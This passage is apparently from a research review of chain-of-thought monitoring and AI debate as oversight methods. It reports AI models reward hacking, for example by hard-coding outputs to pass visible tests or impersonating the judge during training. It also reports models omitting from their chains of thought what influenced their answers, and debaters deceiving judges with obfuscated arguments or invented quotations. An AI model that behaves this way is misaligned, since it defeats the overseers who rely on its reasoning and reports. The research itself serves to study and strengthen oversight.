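About 71% of the chains labelled faithful had correct answers, compared with 31% of those labelled unfaithful. But every combination of label and correctness was well represented, including 281 chains with wrong answers that apparently gave an accurate account of how the model reached them.

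Because of this association, a detector can look good just by recognising wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues found that knowing whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful chains better than any specialised measure they tested. GPT-4o-mini, reading the chains as a grader, did more than recognise wrong answers. It correctly ranked an unfaithful chain as less faithful than a faithful one 83% of the time when both had correct answers, but only 68% when both had wrong answers.

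Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found no consistent link between process faithfulness and correctness. They measured it without human labels. For each step, they worked out which earlier steps logically support it, and then compared two probabilities that the model assigned to it:

hidden dependence = log [ P(step | question, all earlier steps) / P(step | question, supporting steps only) ]

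If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero, and the model relied only on the steps that justify the new one. A larger average over many chains means the model also used earlier text that has no logical role in the new step. Liu and colleagues divided this hidden dependence by the model's total dependence on earlier steps to get its share. On maths problems and questions that combine several facts, a higher share at the answer consistently went with more uncertainty about the answer, but the share's relation to correctness was weak or changed direction.

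Both findings can be true because they concern different measures. People who label chains by reading them may be quick to call a chain unfaithful when it contains errors, and errors are more common when the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues' measure avoids that problem, but both of its probabilities include the question, so a model that copied its answer from a hint in the question would show little hidden dependence. Neither result would justify trusting an answer just because its chain seems faithful.

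### Someone checking an answer

A person who only wants to know whether the answer is right can ignore where the reasoning came from. They need sound steps and the ability to recognise them. If the candle burned for four hours at 2 centimetres an hour, the answer is 8 centimetres, even if the model got it from a professor.

That ability can't be taken for granted. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of three language models to grade analyses of security flaws in computer code. The graders saw the code, the model's chain of thought, its answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by DeepSeek-14B, they chose the right label (correct, partially correct or incorrect) 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

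In one case, the model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program set aside too little memory for a piece of text. All three graders accepted this. But the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it stop at the same null character, so the supposed flaw couldn't occur. The steps supported the conclusion, but one of them was false, and a reader had to know how the functions work to see that.

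A formal proof removes the need for such expertise at each step. The theorem and its proof are written in a precise formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. Given the axioms, a proof that passes establishes that the theorem is true. In this limiting case, support guarantees truth regardless of process faithfulness.

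In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof followed a day later, and OpenAI published both versions that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A mathematician who wants to use the theorem doesn't need to know which ideas the models tried first, or whether the models' notes described those ideas accurately.

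People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. If someone had mistyped the conjecture, Lean would have verified a proof of something else. Outside mathematics, people have more to check. Lean can confirm that 4 × 2 = 8, but not that the candle melts by 2 centimetres an hour.

### Someone watching for misconduct

A person or program that monitors a model for misconduct needs the chain to reveal any misconduct the model plans. Jia and colleagues describe a task in which a model must repair a faulty program and earns a reward if the program passes a set of visible tests. Instead of fixing the fault, the model can write a program that merely returns the expected results. The monitor needs the chain to include that plan, whether or not the chain describes the original fault correctly.

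Researchers call a system monitorable to the extent that a monitor can detect such behaviour. The hint experiments seem to cast doubt on how monitorable models are, because models that so often fail to mention a simple hint may also fail to mention a bad motive. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* argues that a chain of thought can read as a plausible explanation while leaving out what decided the answer.

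Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the evaluator METR, accepted that monitoring chains of thought would miss some misconduct, but considered it promising enough to use alongside other safety methods. Young summarises a similar argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain can be useful without mirroring the model's internal computation, as long as its contents correlate with the behaviour that matters.

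The two sides are partly talking about different inferences. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs and its chain reveals this in 6 of them. The monitor flags those 6 and 1% of the other 990, or about 16 runs in total. A flag then raises the chance of misconduct from 1% to about 38%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.4%. Because the chains are unfaithful in four out of ten cases of misconduct, a clean chain is weak reassurance, but an incriminating one is still strong evidence.

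*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, scores monitors by multiplying the share of misconduct they catch by the share of innocent cases they clear. The monitor in this example would score 0.6 × 0.99, or about 0.59. A monitor that flagged everything would score 0. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

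That comparison matters because a monitor can succeed without getting any information from the chain of thought. In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint that appealed to authority, but a simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well.

Another objection to the hint experiments is that their tasks are too easy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, pointed out that a model can follow a hint with almost no reasoning, so it has little to write down. A complicated plan would take many steps, and the model might have to write them in its chain of thought to carry them out. Jia and Mu's results fit this argument, since their main model depended more on its written reasoning as the problems got harder for it.

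The argument gets weaker as models improve, because problems that once required written reasoning become easy. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. It concludes from this and a second indirect measure that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that monitorability might be fragile.

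There are signs that the decline has begun. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although better aligned. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

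### Training models to show their reasons

Developers may be able to counter this trend through training. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought if it lets a second model predict how the first would answer a changed version of the question. For example, if the prompt contains a professor's opinion, the second model reads the chain and predicts how the first would answer without it. The second model can do this reliably only if the chain reveals whether the opinion affected the answer. When a chain fails, a model rewrites it to state the influence, and the researchers train on the rewritten version.

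For gpt-oss-120b, this raised the monitor's score for detecting such influences by about 35 points on a 100-point scale. The score also penalises false alarms, so the model couldn't improve it by attributing every answer to the professor. The second model's predictions improved by only 2 points on more general changes to the question, such as asking about a different object. Training on cues in favour of an answer also didn't carry over to cues against one.

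Hase and Potts's method improves process faithfulness without necessarily making answers more accurate. It is not designed to stop the model from following the professor. A trained model may be misled as easily as before, and the only difference may be that its stated reasoning mentions the professor's influence.

Jia and colleagues instead change how the model learns from its rewards. In one version, they block the direct connection from the prompt to the answer during training updates, so that what the model learns has to pass through the chain. They tried this and three related methods on arithmetic with hints and on the program-repair task. The methods made shortcut use more visible in the chains and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow wrong hints.

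Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward chains of thought for containing information about the model's own output. The method needs no labelled examples and no monitor. They tested it on three models after earlier training had made their chains of thought less useful to monitors, and monitorability improved in all three.

However, a chain can predict an answer without giving the reason for it. "4 hours at 2 cm an hour" predicts the answer 8 equally well whether the model did the calculation or copied the hint. Hase and Potts' reward can distinguish these cases because it also depends on the model's answer without the hint.

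## Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The graders who accepted a non-existent security flaw had nobody to point out the false step in the model's argument. Debate gives that job to a second model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to oversee AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. The method assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Developers could eventually use the judge's verdicts as a training reward, but most experiments so far have only tested whether judges pick the right answer.

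Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone and the judge questions it. In the standard version, they have the model argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, without telling the judge which. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to this judge.

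### Reading for the judge

The best-known debate experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges answer these questions. But the judges could skim the text for 90 seconds, so they may have paid little attention to the debaters.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the text completely. Most of their debaters were students from New York University's debate team, who stood in for future AI systems. A debate went as follows:

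1. The researchers chose a question about a science-fiction story of roughly 6,000 tokens. Most people had got the question wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but everyone with unlimited time had got it right. The researchers kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.
2. Two debaters read the story, and each received one of the answers to defend. The judge saw only the question and the two answers, and gave a starting probability for each.
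3. The debaters wrote opening statements of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word.
4. The judge could ask questions, updated the probabilities, and either ended the debate or paid a small penalty for another round.

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. Raising p from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the score, slightly more than the 0.15 that three extra rounds subtract. Consultancy worked the same way, except that the consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn.

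In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. In the main tests, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds. The table shows how often judges in the two studies chose the right answer.

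| Debaters or consultants | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A language-model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered much of what the judge lost by not seeing it.

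GPT-4 did poorly in the first study because it quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

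Accuracy alone also misses some overconfidence that lowered judges' scores. A judge who immediately gave each answer 50% would score −1 under the formula above. Judges' average score was higher than that only in debates between people, where it was −0.89.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to two more kinds of text, using Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy, and all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than with no help. But every judge did best when it read the text itself, so debate is useful as a substitute when a judge can't read everything.

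### Better debaters and better consultants

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Debaters face an equally persuasive opponent, while consultants argue unopposed. Judges in the first study were also more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies when people argued instead of GPT-4, although those differences were too small to be certain.

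*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) later tested more models on QuALITY and found that more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. However, all the debaters had already received training that encourages honesty, and a model trained to win might find deceptive strategies that they did not.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

The researchers make half of the consultants defend a wrong answer, so a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will be right exactly half the time. A consultant who could choose its answer might be right far more often. The 54% in the table therefore doesn't show that one honest adviser is nearly useless.

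In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose its side and training it to be as convincing as possible. If the true answer is easier to defend, even a deceptive model will learn to defend it, because doing so earns more reward. Roger estimated a 70% chance that this would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

Khan, the 2024 study's first author, replied that there is no reason to expect true arguments to be more convincing when a non-expert hears only one side. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who read only one might accept it, but a judge in a debate has to compare them.

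Kenton and colleagues agree that the 50/50 split probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They approximated the open version without any training by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's answer when asked directly. On questions about a text, the model's own answer was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with this open consultancy than with a similar form of debate. But when the consultant was wrong, judges tended to believe it, while judges of debates noticed the error much more often.

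Whether consultancy or debate is more accurate overall therefore depends on how often the stronger model is right. Suppose a judge always follows an open consultant, but in debates is right 90% of the time when the model's preferred answer is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. If the model is right on 88% of questions, consultancy scores 88% and debate about 85%. If the model is right on only 70%, consultancy scores 70% and debate 78%. The two methods score the same when the model is right on about 83% of questions.

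Michael and colleagues deliberately made consultancy a worst case to learn what happens when a model argues for something false and its supervisor can't tell. A commenter on Roger's post added that if a model becomes reliable, supervisors will probably concentrate on the cases it gets wrong, which would move the odds back towards 50/50. In the online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger described open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes.

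The two baselines are useful for different decisions. Someone choosing between one adviser and two debaters needs the open baseline. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used this baseline on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate beat it for three of five pairs of models.

### What a verified quotation proves

In Khan and colleagues' debates, a program searched the story for an exact match to each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marked matching quotations as verified and the rest as unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations, but language-model judges sometimes believed unverified ones too.

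As with GopherCite, this check stops a debater from inventing a passage. It proves little more than that the words occur in the story in that order. If a character asks "You broke it?", a debater could present the words as a statement and still pass, because the program ignores the question mark. A debater could also quote only "Vale broke it" from "nobody believed that Vale broke it".

Even a fair quotation can mislead if the debater leaves out enough of the story. In this invented one, a crew on the Moon loses its only radio:

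> Oren found the radio in pieces. "I broke it," Vale said, looking at the floor. That night Oren read the door log. The radio had gone silent at ten, and Vale had been across the crater until noon. Only Dell, Vale's son, had been inside.

The question is who broke the radio. One debater argues that Vale did and quotes '"I broke it," said Vale.' The other argues that Dell did and quotes 'Only Dell had been inside'. Both quotations are accurate, and each gives some support to a different answer.

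The second debater can then quote the sentence showing that Vale was across the crater when the radio went silent, and the one showing that Dell is his son. The judge now knows that the confession was probably false and why Vale might have made it. The first quotation is still accurate, but it no longer supports the answer.

In a consultancy, the model defending Vale would have no opponent to bring up the log. The judge could ask whether anything in the story casts doubt on the confession. The model could reply with another accurate quotation, that Vale was "looking at the floor", and suggest that he was ashamed.

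### Evidence the judge never sees

This kind of omission was common. Michael and colleagues reviewed the consultancies between people in which the judge chose wrongly. In 52% of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. That sample was small, about 13 cases out of 25, but Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of the wrong judgments in their consultancies, from a larger sample.

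Questioning doesn't easily solve this, because a consultant who hides contrary evidence looks much like one who has none. If Vale really had broken the radio, an honest consultant would also have said that nothing in the story contradicted his confession.

Debate relies on the opponent, rather than the judge, to check claims against the text, and the opponent sometimes fails. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong. In 26% of those debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotations. For example, a reader can infer from a story that a character is lonely even if no sentence states it.

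The quotations may matter more than the arguments around them. When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo debaters present only quotations, a language-model judge was more accurate than when it also read their arguments. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because debaters could then lie more easily. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of debate's advantage in such experiments comes from finding evidence for the judge, not from helping the judge check a claim.

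### Where the text decides what is true

The Moon base is fictional, so nothing outside the story can establish who broke the radio. The right answer to a question about fiction is the one the whole story supports, so support and truth coincide. A judge who chooses Vale has made one mistake, which is misjudging what the story supports from selected parts of it.

In these experiments, the answer that counted as right was the one the question writer had marked, and Michael and colleagues told their judges so. Debaters rated the marked answer as completely ambiguous 10% of the time and as wrong about 3% of the time. These ratings show a small gap between the answer key and the text, but they don't measure whether the text matches the world.

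Kenton and colleagues included some questions about the real world, but this did not separate support from truth either. In one test, the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer to a science question, so the source was right by design.

Suppose instead that the story about the radio is an incident report from a real base, and the door log is faulty. Vale was inside at ten and did break the radio. Two skilled debaters who can quote only the report should still lead a careful judge to blame Dell. Every quotation would pass the check, and the verdict would be supported but false. The debater arguing that Vale did it could object that the log might be wrong, but would have no quotation to prove it.

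A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let a be the chance that a judge correctly identifies which of two answers the text supports, and π the share of texts that support the true answer. If the other texts support the false one and the judge has no other evidence, then:

P(true verdict) = π × a + (1 − π) × (1 − a)

With the accuracies of Khan and colleagues' human judges, 78% for consultancy and 88% for debate, the results are:

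| Share of texts that are right | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78% | 88% |
| 90% | 72% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 39% | 35% |

The experiments on stories correspond to the top row. Debate still helps when 90% of the texts are right, but when most of them are wrong, it makes the judge more likely to pick the false answer. People would rarely choose to rely on a mostly wrong collection, but for some questions, like the one about Red Bull, most of the pages a search finds may support the false answer.

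Khan and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit. They expect useful debates to rest on verifiable evidence, such as quotations from trusted sources. But someone has to decide which sources to trust. The program can't do that because it only matches words, so it would also verify a quotation from the satirical article about eating rocks.

### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test debate with false sources by adapting the experiments on retrieval. They would need factual questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't, and a document for each question. In half of the documents, they would change the key fact so that the text supports the wrong answer. They would score every verdict twice, once on whether it matches the document and once on whether it is true.

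The most informative experiment would compare debaters who can quote only the document with debaters who can also quote other sources. In the first group, debate should raise the score against the document, but lower the score against the world whenever the document is false. In the second group, a debater might show that a false document is wrong by quoting a more accurate source. The judge would then have to decide which source to believe, which isn't necessary when debaters can quote only one.

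None of the debate studies described here did this, and it is hard to find a published one that did. The closest is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Its 68 judges assessed 121 claims about Covid-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The debaters, both GPT-4o, cited outside sources.

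Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. When a consultant defended a false answer to a judge who had started out right, the judge ended up wrong about half the time.

These claims are about the world, so a judge could follow a source accurately and still be wrong. But Rahman and colleagues did not vary the reliability of the debaters' sources, and the correct answers came from experts who had checked the claims against journal articles. If one of those articles was mistaken, a judge misled by it would have been marked correct.

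## Debates where no text settles the answer

A debate over a text can show only what the text supports, and some questions have no text to consult. For example, if a model has just finished a large piece of software, nobody has written down whether it works. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed what researchers call recursive debate, in which debaters split a large claim into smaller ones, pick one to argue about, and split it again, until they disagree about something the judge can check directly.

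### From a large claim to a small one

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code, and claims that the library behaves differently.
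4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the program runs on a different version of the library.

The judge now only has to look up which version is installed. The documentation supports the author's claim about the library, but checking the machine can show that the documentation doesn't apply. Debaters who halve an argument every round can get from a million steps to one in 20 rounds.

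For the verdict to be true, the smaller claims must support the larger one each time a claim is split. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found from experiments with human debaters that a dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression. They therefore let the opponent dispute both the claims themselves and whether the claims supported the answer.

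The final check must also be accurate. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) pointed out that a debater who chooses the claims could steer the argument toward subjects on which the judge is biased. Irving agreed that this was a big issue and gave the example of using such methods to judge AI safety research, since people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

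Finally, debaters can narrow a million steps down to the false one in 20 rounds only if they pick the half that contains it every time, so they need to know roughly where the error is.

### One error in a hundred steps

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often make the errors in an argument very hard to find. The dishonest debater builds the argument from many plausible steps without knowing which few are wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't locate the errors either. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to this problem among the things debate needs in order to work.

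They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater could still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could identify a false one for any X could also factor the number.

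Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. A judge who checks one step at random will find the error 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge will see a correct step, just as in a sound argument. If the judge starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error, checking different steps has this effect:

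| Steps checked, all correct | Chance of this if one step is wrong | Chance that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 95 | 5% | 95.2% |

The judge has to check nearly the whole argument to be about 95% sure, so the debate saves almost no work. If the judge also wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, a sound argument will survive 95 checks only 38% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe the same dilemma in their analysis of how a person can question a single model's claim. Each extra check makes the person more likely to catch a false claim but also more likely to reject a true one.

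Random checks work much better on an argument that fails only if many of its steps are wrong. If an argument with 100 steps fails only when at least 30 are wrong, 10 random checks would catch an error in a failed argument about 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust only arguments small enough or robust enough for such checks to work, and they believed that many important decisions have no such argument.

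The honest debater can't win just by insisting that an argument has an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct convincing obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. It is unclear how far this extends to other subjects, and Barnes later thought it plausible that their general recipe doesn't work for every claim.

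### Estimating where the error might be

The original theory of debate avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) removed that assumption, but its method requires a debater to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge.

In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the debaters still explore only part of the argument, and the honest side doesn't have to find the error. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover picks one subclaim and guesses whether its estimate is too low, too high or about right. They then repeat the process with that subclaim. At the end, a person judges the last claim, and the prover receives:

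reward = guess × (answer − estimate)

The guess is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The answer is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to reward the prover for spotting estimates that are inconsistent with one another.

In a simplified version of the 100-step argument, the estimator could state that exactly one step is wrong, without identifying which. It would consistently assign a probability of 0% to the conclusion and 99% to each step. If the prover picked a step and guessed "too low", it would gain 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other. Its average gain would be zero, so it couldn't benefit from an error that neither side can locate.

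The drawback is that the estimator could give the same numbers when all 100 steps are correct. An honest prover would then gain only 0.01, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a reward only for stable arguments, in which small doubts about the subclaims can't overturn the claim. They measure this with a number ρ:

P(claim changes) ≤ ρ × (largest probability that any one subclaim changes)

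If a claim depends on three subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 3. If any two of the three are enough, ρ is 1.5, because at least two have to fail together. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A sixth of all the studies could be badly flawed without reversing the majority, so ρ is 4.

The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is split. Splitting a claim into three parts four times produces 81 claims at the bottom. The guaranteed reward is then 1/243 if every claim has to be true, but about 1/8 if two out of three are enough at each split. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's winnings below this amount, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the precision required. It also grows with the number of subclaims in each split, by a factor of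 about 500 for three and a billion for ten.

The guarantee also requires the prover to know the correct answer to every subclaim in its argument. The estimator needs access to the same abilities as the prover, since a much stronger prover could hide things from it. Training must also lead both models to the strategies that the theory describes. The first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

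If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't distinguish true arguments of that kind from false ones. Barnes replied to the 2025 post that the method doesn't solve her original examples. She had always seen the problem as how to distinguish sound arguments from obfuscated ones, not how to reject both.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with prover-estimator debate on the QuALITY reading questions. Neither side clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly zero or negative. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the debates were too shallow to test obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou think the result reveals a gap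 between the behavior rewarded in theory and the behavior models learn in training, but they don't regard it as a refutation of the theory.

### A critic the judge has to check

Simpler debates have produced better results on problems that a judge can partly check. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison was open consultancy, which has no critic. The score in the table averages how well the judge identified correct answers and how well it identified incorrect ones. The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

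| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the last two rows are not statistically significant. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers. The judges also tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. A critic that points to a specific input on which a program fails gives the judge something to test, but this helps only if the judge tests it.

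Five pairs are too few to separate these two conditions from each other or from the models' general ability. The benefit came almost entirely from the critic's first message. Verdicts with and without further rebuttals matched 94% to 99% of the time in the three successful pairs. Adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit there didn't come simply from more computation.

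### Debate as a training reward

Elasky and colleagues tested judges' verdicts but did not train models on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on such verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, another model's judgments provide the training reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

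Researchers trained one model to play two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice answered a maths problem, and Bob wrote a short critique of the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and was not trained. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but, except in one comparison, used them only to measure progress.

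| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with known answers. Later in training, Alice's reward kept rising without Bob while her accuracy fell, and soon nearly all her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without known answers can't tell when to stop training, so this stability may be worth more to them than two extra points.

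Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think this is the likely default when training with debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob often bluffed or invented quotations from Alice. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues in which Alice's accuracy improved but the critic's exploitation of the judge got worse.

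The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a right answer can follow from bad reasoning, so pointing out a false step didn't always settle the verdict. The judge might then have had to solve the whole problem, which removes much of the advantage that recursive debate is supposed to provide.

In another experiment, the researchers kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob using the correct answers. Bob learned to label the solutions as right or wrong accurately when they rewarded him for the labels, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or its feedback was too noisy.

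### True answers that lose

Bob's difficulty is an example of a general weakness of debate: a debater can know the right answer and still lose because it can't produce support that the judge can follow. The answer is then true but, as far as the judge can tell, unsupported.

Barnes and Christiano note that an expert may be justifiably 90% confident from experience with many similar cases, yet have no argument that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes gives the example of a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing paired translations. It might translate a sentence correctly but have little evidence to show a judge who doesn't speak the language.

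When an explicit argument exists, the judge may not be certain enough about its steps. In the physics experiments, two honest arguments had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any single step at the bottom was between roughly 100% and 96%, so the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Such small differences matter because if 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 29%.

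The evidence may also be hard to cite. In a debate about icebergs, one researcher judged that the honest side would probably lose on a particular step because they had not considered which Wikipedia quotations would be available. Similarly, GopherCite could quote Red Bull's slogan but no page that denied it.

If the judge rejects an answer because its defender couldn't support it, users should treat the answer as unproven rather than false. Prover-estimator debate can reject true answers by design, because the prover loses whenever its argument is unstable. How many true answers debate would reject depends on how often experts and models can find stable arguments for what they know, and nobody has measured this frequency well.

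### Arguments that don't describe the debater's thinking

Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest argument, like an obfuscated one, can differ from the reasoning that led the debater to its view. An honest debater may have reached its answer by intuition or a shortcut, and then have to construct a longer argument that the judge can follow. Such a difference is therefore not a reliable sign of obfuscation.

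Debate therefore doesn't require process faithfulness, as long as the judge can check what the debaters say. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. The organiser can pick one of the schedule's requirements at random and compare it with the records for speakers and rooms. If at least one of the J requirements is violated, this check finds a violation with probability at least 1/J, however the model made the schedule. A machine-checked proof is the extreme case, because every step is checked.

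The debater's own reasoning can still matter indirectly. If an argument follows the way a debater understands the subject, the debater will probably know where to look for an error. If the argument is only a translation for the judge, both debaters may not know where to look, and obfuscated arguments work by creating this situation. Barnes hopes for a form of debate that would let judges distinguish these cases.

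Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict doesn't determine which true statements a debater chooses to present.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Some questions, such as many moral dilemmas, have no agreed answer to score a verdict against. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used such questions to test the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They reasoned that a debater lies only if it believes its claim is false, so they first had to find out what each model believed.

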